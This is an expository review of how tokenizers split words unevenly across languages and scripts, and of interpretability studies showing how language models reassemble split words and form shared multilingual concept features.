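# Tokenization fragmentation and the formation of shared concepts in multilingual language models

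## Tokens, layers and shared concept features

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and can represent a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers normally choose its vocabulary before they train the model. Most common English words become one token each, but a word with the same meaning in Amharic, Burmese or Odia may be split into many tokens. This imbalance is known as fragmentation.

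Models trained on many languages also develop internal units that respond to the same meaning across languages. Researchers suspect that these shared units help a model apply what it learned in one language to another. Fragmentation could plausibly interfere with these units, because a model has to combine the pieces of a split word (a process called detokenization) before it can do much with the word's meaning.

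### How a tokenizer cuts text

Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method from data compression because translation systems with a fixed list of whole words had no good way to handle rare ones. The method starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

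The toy example has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", each with a mark at its end. The first merge joins "r" to the end mark, because two of the words end in "r". The second makes "lo", the third makes "low", and the fourth joins "e" to the final "r" to make a word-ending "er". The tokenizer then splits "lower", which was not in the list, into "low" and "er" by applying the merges in the order it learned them. None of the merges applies to "newest", so it stays split into single letters, even though all its letters occurred in the training words.

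Developers choose the number of merges, and the vocabulary size is that number plus the number of starting symbols. The training algorithm selects merges by frequency, so a language that makes up little of the tokenizer's training text gets few of them.

Many newer tokenizers start one level further down, from bytes instead of characters, a design that came in with OpenAI's GPT-2. A byte has 256 possible values. As Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, explain, such a vocabulary keeps all 256 as tokens, which guarantees that it can encode any text at all: a character with no token of its own simply comes out as its bytes. This is byte fallback. (Other tokenizers start from characters and hold the byte tokens in reserve, with the same result for a character they lack.)

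How many bytes a character has depends on UTF-8, the standard way of storing text. Unicode assigns every character a number, and UTF-8 writes that number in one to four bytes, by rules that Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out. In the one-byte form the first bit is a marker and seven bits remain, enough for 128 characters: the unaccented Latin letters, the digits and basic punctuation. The two-byte form spends five of its sixteen bits on markers, which leaves eleven and allows numbers up to 2,047. The three-byte form has sixteen usable bits and reaches 65,535. Here are four letters for an "n" sound, and the Chinese character for "sun":

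| Character | Script | Unicode number (hexadecimal) | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Latin | 006E | 6E |
| н | Cyrillic | 043D | D0 BD |
| ن | Arabic | 0646 | D9 86 |
| न | Devanagari | 0928 | E0 A4 A8 |
| 日 | Chinese | 65E5 | E6 97 A5 |

The number of bytes a character takes depends on its script's place in the Unicode list. Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) point out in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* that the two-byte form has room for only 1,920 characters, while the main Chinese block alone holds 20,992. Devanagari is a small script, but its characters take three bytes because their numbers begin at 2,304, a little past the two-byte limit. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) notes that Latin letters with diacritics take two bytes rather than one, though English seldom uses them.

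Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call this byte count the encoding floor, meaning the number of tokens a character takes when no merge applies to it. The name is slightly misleading, since merges can take a language far below the floor. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, describes how a tokenizer that never learned to join the three bytes of the Devanagari letter in the table splits it into three tokens. A word of five such characters becomes fifteen tokens. The floor matters much only for languages that the vocabulary covers poorly. Russian letters have a floor of two, but Zhang and colleagues found that fallback bytes make up only 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text under the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, an open model from Alibaba, compared with 45% in Amharic.

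Every byte after the first in a multi-byte character comes from the same set of 64 values in all scripts, as Jang and colleagues describe. A Hindi word and a Chinese word that both fall back to bytes can therefore share tokens even if their meanings are unrelated. The number of tokens a word takes also doesn't determine whether another language uses the same tokens. For example, "table" can be a single token that English and French share, while a common Chinese word can be a single token that neither of them uses.

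### What the layers do with tokens

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it looks up in a table with one row per token. In Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, each row has 4,096 numbers. A token gets the same row whether it appears in a French sentence or an English one, and two different tokens start with different rows even if they are translations of each other.

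That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at its position. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ when it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)},\dots,x_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(\ell+1)} = a_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(a_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

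The first step, attention, computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. The second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that works on each position separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes attention as moving information between token positions and the MLP as processing it within each position. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

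Each layer runs once per token position, so a six-token word gets about six times as much computation as a one-token word, but it doesn't get more layers. In Llama 2 7B, both words pass through 32 layers in sequence. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the whole word is first available to the model at its last token. The model must combine the tokens within the same 32 layers that it uses to process the word's meaning and prepare a prediction.

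### How researchers find concept features

A concept feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) that responds to a meaning rather than a particular string. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" for a mental representation that different languages express with different words. For example, the concept MILL covers English "mill", French "moulin" and Spanish "molino". Single MLP neurons mostly don't correspond to single concepts. Lindsey and colleagues describe the typical neuron as polysemantic, meaning that it is active for several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many neurons.

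Sparse autoencoders are one way to separate the features mixed together in an activation vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. It expands a vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature values, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then reconstructs the original approximately as $\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$. Training penalises both the error in $\hat{x}$ and the number or size of the non-zero entries in $z$. The trained network therefore approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, and people can often name a direction by reading the texts on which it is most active. The method finds features that are useful for reconstructing its own training sample, so if that sample is mostly English, features for other languages may be missing or crude,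 and the languages can look less alike inside the model than they are.

A transcoder is built like an autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation, while an autoencoder's features describe a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes it easier to trace a chain of features from input to answer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their replacement model copies the attention weights from the original model and treats them as given. This limits its use for studying split words, because attention carries information from one piece of a word to the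 next.

Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The experimenter runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input, replacing the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the output changes in the expected way, the patched activation carried the information. Körner and colleagues illustrate this with translation. They take the vectors at the last token of the word for "mill" in Spanish-to-English and Polish-to-Russian prompts, average them, and insert the average while the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the model outputs "moulin", the average held the concept MILL in a form the model can express in French, even though none of the averaged vectors came from prompts involving French.

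The experiment covered 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model built mainly for European languages, and used 256 pairs of concepts. For most language pairs, the patched run produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as the model translated the same word when asked directly, and this was true from early in training. A closer reading of the outputs showed that part of the apparent gain came from changes in behaviour, such as translating a word that the model would otherwise have copied because it is spelled like a word in the other language (French "coin" means "corner"). The core result still holds, but the experiment starts from the last token of the word, where the pieces may already have combined, so it provides little evidence about how they combine.

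Feature sharing, the degree to which the same features respond to the same meaning in different languages, needs a number as well. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, count the text sequences in each of five languages on which a feature is active, turn the counts into proportions $p_l$, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l,$$

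rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0. One that is equally active in all five languages scores 1, and one split evenly between two of them scores about 0.43. The score measures breadth and nothing else. A feature for digits would do very well on it without representing any concept that needs translating.

### Early, middle and late layers

These methods have produced a rough picture of a multilingual model. The early layers are closely tied to the input language and its tokens, the middle layers hold the largest share of features common to several languages, and the late layers prepare output in one language.

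Harrasse and colleagues measured how widely features are shared across languages in twelve-layer models they trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the English share of the training data from 90% down to 20%, equal to that of each other language, and sampled the activations for their transcoders equally from the five languages. In every mixture, the entropy score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. A model trained without English showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Shared features in the middle layers evidently form without translation into English, though English-heavy models may tend to translate everything into English there, as some earlier work proposed. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares the internal vectors of translated sentence pairs with those of unrelated pairs,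 and finds that the two are most distinct in the middle layers and much less so at either end of the network.

The pattern did not appear in a set of four-layer models, whose layers all scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that a model needs a minimum size to show the pattern. They may be right, but the small models were also trained on a different kind of text (simple children's stories), so depth is only one possible explanation.

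A stronger challenge comes from Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*. At each of the 16 layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and trained a simple classifier to identify the language from about 200. The classifier's macro F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.91 at the first layer and never dropped below 0.88. Translations of one sentence into Portuguese, Spanish and French also grouped by language at every layer, including the middle ones.

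This shows that the middle layers retain information about the input language. They could still contain shared concept features, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge, because a vector of 2,048 numbers has room for a direction that marks Portuguese alongside others that mark mills and skirts. Averaging over a sentence probably skews the result too, since it preserves the language signal, which is constant, but blurs the concepts, which change from word to word. Some of what the classifier detects may also be script. Thai, the only language in the data written in Thai script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares Devanagari with several others, stayed between 0.74 and 0.77. The three-part picture is best read as describing proportions, with shared features most common in the middle layers and language identity present throughout.

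Arabic fits the pattern less well than the other languages in the Harrasse models. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, and the layers up to the third reassembled them. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the models' weaker performance in Arabic to this fragmentation. But Arabic also differs from French and German in its script, its grammar and its distance from English, and most real models are trained on far less text in Arabic than in English. Does splitting a word into more pieces change the layer at which its concept appears, or weaken the concept? And when a language shares few features with others, is the cause the tokenizer, or the language itself and the model's training data in it?

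## Why some languages are split into more pieces

### Fertility and token premium

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. If a tokenizer cuts a text of $W$ words into $T$ tokens, its fertility on that text is

$$F = \frac{T}{W}.$$

Token premium compares translations. It is the number of tokens a text needs in a language $L$ divided by the number its English translation needs. Since the token count equals fertility times the number of words, the premium breaks into two factors:

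$$P_L = \frac{T_L}{T_{\text{en}}} = \frac{F_L}{F_{\text{en}}} \times \frac{W_L}{W_{\text{en}}}.$$

A language with long words can therefore have high fertility and only a modest premium, because it needs fewer words for the same content.

OpenAI's announcement *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) lists token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages, under an older tokenizer and the new one. The table combines three of those counts with the number of words in each version of the greeting, where a word is anything between two spaces.

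| | Words | Tokens (older) | Fertility | Premium | Tokens (GPT-4o) | Fertility | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 27 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 24 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 17 | 90 | 5.29 | 3.33 | 31 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| Turkish | 13 | 39 | 3.00 | 1.44 | 30 | 2.31 | 1.25 |

The English and Hindi versions have the same number of words, so the Hindi premium comes entirely from fertility. The Turkish version has only 13 words, partly because Turkish attaches endings where English uses separate words ("tanıştığımıza" means roughly "at our having met"). GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the Turkish words into more pieces than the Hindi words, but the Turkish premium is still slightly lower.

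One greeting is a small and rather easy sample. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured Hindi on 2,009 translated sentences and found premiums of 4.78 for GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 for GPT-4o's.

Both measures have problems. Fertility requires counting words, and linguists have no agreed definition of a word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Eastern Canadian Inuktitut has a single word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". For this reason, *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares total token counts on translated text instead of using fertility. This is the premium without the division by English. But premiums depend on the translator. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights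 under the same tokenizer, so small gaps between languages mean little.

Premiums far below 1 are usually a warning sign. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) report a premium of 0.29 for simplified Chinese under the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, and suppose that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, and their breakdown of the vocabulary shows only ten characters of that length. More likely, the tokenizer, which has no byte fallback, replaced long runs of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. *Inherited Weights* describes the same fault in the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, and omits the affected figures.

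Despite its flaws, fertility is more relevant than the premium to the study of shared concepts, because the model has to combine the pieces of each word. A Turkish word split into three pieces requires the same work however long the sentence is. Most published figures are premiums, though, because researchers can compare them across languages.

### How large the premiums are

The first broad measurements date from 2023. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa et al., 2023) found that the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4 used about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar et al., 2023) averaged token counts by script and found that languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, took up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script.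 OpenAI charged by the token, so Telugu speakers paid more for the same request. In a summarisation test, most prompts in Telugu or Amharic could not fit even one worked example within ChatGPT's 4,096-token limit.

Newer models still have the problem. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, ran the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 on translated text in 111 languages. These are the premiums for the thirteen languages other than English that they went on to study closely, grouped here by the number of bytes a typical letter takes:

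| Script | Premium under Qwen3's tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Latin (mostly one byte) | Vietnamese 1.43, Tok Pisin 2.02, Hungarian 2.13, Southern Sotho 2.20, Māori 2.33, Scottish Gaelic 2.41 |
| Cyrillic, Arabic (two bytes) | Serbian 2.36, Persian 2.62 |
| Ethiopic, Devanagari, Gujarati, Burmese, Odia (three bytes) | Amharic 4.12, Hindi 4.46, Gujarati 6.80, Burmese 9.02, Odia 9.79 |

Mehta and colleagues found that script predicts a language's premium better than the amount of data available in that language. Hindi has plenty of text and Tok Pisin has very little, but Hindi's premium is more than twice as high. Text length doesn't explain the differences, since almost all the languages in the comparison needed between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as English (the comparison left out Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which need far fewer). Official support doesn't predict the premium either,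 since Alibaba lists Odia and Burmese among Qwen3's languages but not Māori.

In ordinary prose, an English token covers roughly four or five characters. If Hindi has about as many characters as English but 4.46 times as many tokens, each Hindi token covers about one character. On the same assumption, Odia, with nearly ten times as many tokens as English, uses about two tokens per character, so the tokenizer must break many Odia letters into bytes.

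*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports that Qwen3 splits Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian almost into single characters. The paper also counts how many different token sequences can spell the same sentence. For Gujarati, the average is on the order of 10 under Qwen3 and $10^{60}$ under Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Qwen3's average can be that low only if its vocabulary contains hardly any Gujarati tokens longer than one character. Many Armenian sentences have just one possible sequence under Qwen3.

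Alibaba has since enlarged the vocabulary. According to Digital Watch's *Qwen3.5 debuts with hybrid architecture and expanded multimodal capabilities*, Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens and covers 201 languages, up from 119. Mehta and colleagues found lower premiums for several languages with the Qwen3.5 tokenizer, though languages in non-Latin scripts remain at a disadvantage. By contrast, Arimbur and colleagues compared DeepSeek's tokenizer files and found that V4.1-Flash has the same vocabulary and merges as DeepSeek-V3.

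### Causes of unequal splitting

Running the same sentences through different tokenizers shows the effect of a tokenizer's training mix most directly, because the language, script and content stay fixed. Arimbur and colleagues did this for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. In their table of premiums below, the two Sarvam tokenizers come from Sarvam AI, a company that builds models for Indian languages.

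| Language (script) | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 4.43 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 5.04 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 3.16 | 2.37 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 9.73 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 8.93 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
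| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 1.78 |

Most of the Hindi and Bengali premium under GPT-4 evidently came from the vocabulary. Sarvam-1 nearly removes it with a vocabulary of 68,096 tokens, about a third the size of GPT-4o's, so the choice of tokens matters more here than their number. Sarvam-1's premiums look somewhat better than they are, however, because it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English. Everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi are nearly the same language, but Sarvam-1's premium is 1.14 for Hindi and 7.41 for Urdu, presumably because its vocabulary has very few tokens in Arabic script.

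Mizo's premium stays close to 2 under every tokenizer. Mizo is written in Latin script, so it can reuse pieces that the tokenizers learned from English, which probably keeps its premium below Odia's. None of these vocabularies seems to contain many pieces specific to Mizo, so the table can't show how low the premium would be if one did.

Bytes per character matter most for scripts that a vocabulary covers poorly. Churchill and Skiena found 195 three-byte characters in GPT-2's vocabulary, 1,056 in GPT-4's and 4,561 in GPT-4o's. Each tokenizer splits any other three-byte character into two or three tokens. Even a tokenizer that handles Hindi well, such as GPT-4o's, has to use some merges to build single letters, whereas unaccented Latin letters are already single bytes.

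Tokenizers split some languages more finely than others even when the training data is balanced, so the training mix can't be the only cause. Ahia and colleagues trained byte-level tokenizers on translations of the same text, with one language per script, and token counts still differed at every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000. The tokenizer of Harrasse and colleagues likewise split Arabic finely despite equal amounts of text. In a much larger test, Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language so that no two languages shared a vocabulary. Even with the same amount of text and the same vocabulary size, token counts varied widely between languages.

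At a vocabulary size of 65,536, the overlap in tokens between a tokenizer's training text and the test sentences accounted for 24% of the variation in token counts between languages. The length of the tokens in use accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces in the text for 16%. Together, the three accounted for only 30%.

Correlations like these can mislead, so Arnett and colleagues also changed the suspected causes. For seven languages with high token counts, they retrained the tokenizers on translated text with the same content as the English training text. Token counts fell by only about 1%. This suggests that the quality and subject of the training text matter little, but the new text did not clearly raise the overlap they had measured, which weakens the test. A larger vocabulary reduced token counts in every language but left the gaps between languages about as wide. The gaps shrank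 considerably when they chose a separate vocabulary size for each language to reach a common token count.

Rules for splitting at spaces were another substantial cause. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, and no merge can cross those boundaries. Vietnamese puts a space between syllables, so its word for "language", "ngôn ngữ", needs at least two tokens under this rule. When Arnett and colleagues trained tokenizers that could merge across spaces, average token counts fell and varied less between languages at every vocabulary size they tried.

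Some splitting rules also cut inside words. Arnett and colleagues describe common rules that split Hindi, Tamil and Sinhala words at vowel signs and other marks, because the rules group these marks with punctuation. No amount of Hindi training text would help, since the tokenizer can't learn a merge across the break. Such rules may partly explain why Qwen splits Indian languages into nearly single characters. They can't explain the splitting of Armenian, which writes its vowels as ordinary letters.

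The effect of word structure is harder to isolate. Byte-pair encoding gives a word its own token only if that exact string is frequent. An English noun has two common forms, but a Hungarian noun has dozens, so its mentions are spread over many strings, few of which are frequent enough. Under Qwen3's tokenizer, Hungarian has a premium of 2.13, while Vietnamese, which has no inflection, has a premium of 1.43. Both use Latin script, and Mehta and colleagues class both as high-resource. The gap fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two languages differ in too many other ways. After Arnett and colleagues had adjusted vocabulary sizes and allowed merges across spaces, the two remaining influences were bytes per character and the length of text a language needs for the same content.

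Arimbur and colleagues compared where tokenizers cut Hindi and Marathi words with a reference list that divides inflected words into stems and endings. About 34% of the best tokenizer's cuts within words matched the list, compared with about 15% for cutting after every character. Most pieces of a split word therefore don't correspond to a unit of meaning, and the model has to recover the stem and endings by itself.

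### What a better tokenizer can remove

Developers can remove a premium that comes from vocabulary allocation, most easily before training. Odia's premium, for example, falls from 12.48 under GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.43 under Sarvam's. For models that are already trained, Churchill and Skiena propose adding a token for each character that the tokenizer splits, with an embedding calculated so that the model treats the token like the original pieces. They tried this on Llama 3.2 1B in 12 languages, without further training, and the model's final vectors often stayed similar. This is a modest form of vocabulary expansion because it joins bytes into letters but leaves the letters of a word separate.

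Fragmentation depends partly on how a language forms words. A larger share of the vocabulary would let a tokenizer store more Hungarian word forms whole, but each form would still be rarer than its English counterpart, so the model would have fewer examples from which to learn its embedding. Merging across spaces doesn't help with this either. It can lower the token premium by joining short, frequent words while leaving long inflected words in as many pieces as before.

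If a model shares few features between English and Odia, Odia's high premium is only one possible cause, just as fragmentation was only one possible cause for Arabic. Comparing Odia under two tokenizers keeps the language fixed, but it changes both how many tokens Odia text takes and which of those tokens also appear in other languages. When Odia is split into bytes, it shares tokens with Burmese and Amharic, but the longer Odia tokens that lower the premium appear in almost no other language.

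## How a model reassembles a split word

Llama 2's tokenizer splits the English word "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model can't get the word's meaning by adding up the meanings of its pieces. It has to gather the earlier pieces at the last token, "astern", and turn them into one representation, a process called detokenization. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from English.

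### The whole word forms at its last token

The name "detokenization" comes from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), which studied models with modified MLPs that made single neurons easier to interpret. Some neurons in the early layers responded to the last token of a particular word, such as the "ing" of Trend|ing. Others responded to the token "die" in only one language, either German, Dutch or Afrikaans, and none of these responded to it in English. A token that several languages share can therefore take on a language-specific meaning within a few layers.

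Neurons near the output did the opposite. One was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model write st|rag|glers. Elhage and colleagues described these findings, which are only a handful of examples, as very preliminary. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) later built the idea into a general hypothesis, in which a model's layers go through four stages: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening.

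Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for a measurable trace of reassembly in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At every layer, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single activation vector, to identify the current token and its neighbours. (Layer numbers in this section start from zero.) On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a split word, it collapsed within the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The same happened at the last token of names such as "Star Wars", but much less at their first and middle tokens.

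Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure, and they interpret it as a by-product of the whole word replacing its pieces. They also tried to use it to list the words that each model treats as units, but for Llama 2 the procedure recovered under 2% of the split words in a set of Wikipedia articles. "Erasure" is probably too strong a word, because a failed probe shows only that the information is no longer in the form the probe was trained to read.

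Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last token comes to represent the whole word. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces between words while keeping them in their usual positions, so "ing" still came at the end. A classifier then labelled each vector as a word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbours. Using the vector at the last token, it reached 89% accuracy at layer 13, where guessing would give 50%. Using the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the signal depends on the word being complete. The classifier mislabelled some rare words, such as "Unitarianism", as nonwords.

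Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the vector represents by splitting words that are normally single tokens, as in ca|ts, and comparing the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding table. From layer 8 onwards, the closest row was usually the original word's, and the match rate peaked at over 80% around layer 15. When a typo broke a word into unfamiliar pieces, the vector matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

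Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row in the table, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing X with the vector from the word's last token. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces of the word in 64% of cases. It can therefore recover the spelling from a vector in which Feucht's probes could no longer find the tokens. For 22.6% of the words, the test failed at every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no internal entry for these words, but the test could also fail for other reasons, since the model was never given a mid-layer vector as input during training.

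### Measuring whether a split succeeds

These experiments show where the whole word appears in the network, but not which parts of the network produce it. Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked this out in detail for Llama 2 7B in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens in the canonical tokenization and fed them to the model in pieces. For example, "poor" is one token, but the vocabulary also contains "po" and "or", so they could compare what the model computes for po|or with what it computes for the single token.

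Their measure of success is canonicity. Let $h_{\text{split}}$ be the residual stream at the last piece of the split word after layer 30 of 32, and $h_{\text{whole}}$ the residual stream at the same layer when the word is a single token. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$C = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert}.$$

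A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the model ends up in nearly the same state whether or not the word is split. Busigin and Pinter compare the vectors just before the final layer because that layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

The measure tracks what the model does next. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token agreed with its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time. In the lowest fifth, it agreed 24% of the time. Two splits of the same word can give very different results:

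| Word | Pieces | Canonicity | Three most likely next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | (whole) | | in, on, below |
| | sh, own | 0.96 | in, on, below |
| | show, n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | (whole) | | household, income, sal |
| | med, ian | 0.92 | et, income, of |
| | media, n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |
| cried | (whole) | | out, comma, the |
| | c, ried | 0.92 | out, comma, the |
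| | cr, ied | 0.29 | ie, it, e |

In the failed splits of "shown" and "median", the model treats the final "n" as the start of a new word and continues it to "nights" or "nation". Busigin and Pinter chose these words from the ones with the largest gaps, so they aren't typical. But they show that a linguistically sensible split can fail. The model does far better when "shown" is split into "sh" and "own" than when it is split into its stem and ending, "show" and "n".

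### Attention brings the pieces together and the MLP combines them

Both pieces affect whether a split succeeds, so Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits that share one piece, with one split high in canonicity and the other low. For example, po|or (0.91) and err|or (0.48) share their last piece, while fo|lder (0.94) and fo|od (0.51) share their first. There were 6,409 pairs with the same last piece and 6,254 with the same first piece.

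They then applied activation patching, for example by taking the output of one component at the last token of po|or and inserting it at the same place while the model processed err|or. If $s$ is the similarity between the resulting vector and the model's vector for the whole word "poor", the score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}} - s_{\text{failed}}}.$$

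A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the model ended up as close to "poor" when processing err|or as it does when processing po|or.

Because po|or and err|or end in the same token, their last positions start with the same embedding. Any difference between them has to come from the earlier piece, and only attention can move information from one position to another. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, the largest effect of any single component at any layer. Patching before layer 1 had no effect.

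The pair fo|lder and fo|od gave the reverse result. Both words give attention the same first piece to read, and patching the layer 1 attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries information about the earlier piece to the last position, and that the MLP combines this information with the piece already there.

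The evidence is stronger for attention's role than for the MLP's. The MLP's output for fo|lder would reflect the piece "lder" even if the MLP had not combined it with anything, so the 53% doesn't prove that the MLP combined the pieces. The pairs with the same last piece, such as po|or and err|or, offer better evidence, since their MLP outputs can differ only because of what attention has brought in. Patching the MLP output at layer 2 still closed 28% of the gap for these pairs, so the MLPs appear to use both pieces.

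Early attention could also be important in ordinary text, which would make the 53% less interesting. Busigin and Pinter checked this with pairs of two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no reassembly. They had to change the measure slightly because a phrase has no single-token version. Under the new measure, the same patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words. Patching the layer 1 attention output also made the model's top prediction match the one for the correct whole word 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. An attention vector from an unrelated word raised the figure only to 3.9%.

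Kaplan and colleagues found the same order of events using different methods. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a two-token word attends much more to the preceding token than a single-token word does. From layer 3 onward it attends less, which suggests that the information from the preceding token has already been transferred. They also deleted the MLP updates to the residual stream that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could then read from the last token fell from 85% to 18%. This test is partly circular, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the result resemble it less.

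A second experiment from Kaplan and colleagues avoids the problem by testing what the model can do with the word. They split country names in two and asked for each country's capital. The model answered 88% of these questions correctly. Deleting randomly chosen MLP updates reduced accuracy to 74%, but deleting the same number of updates that resembled the country's name reduced it to 41%.

The two groups disagree about how the MLP helps reassemble the word. Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval from an inner lexicon, in which the pieces act as a key and the MLP returns a stored word. Busigin and Pinter reject this account for the individual word. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden step. But they scaled the MLP's output,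 which comes after any lookup. A retrieved vector added at half strength would probably also have about half its effect, so the question remains open.

### How attention finds the right pieces

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the earlier positions. In Llama 2 7B, three heads contribute the most to reassembling split words. Patching head 27 of layer 1 closed 17% of the gap on its own, and patching it together with heads 24 and 28 closed 39%. The output of these heads only slightly resembles the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with about −0.01 for the other heads. This fits the idea that attention supplies information that the MLP then combines.

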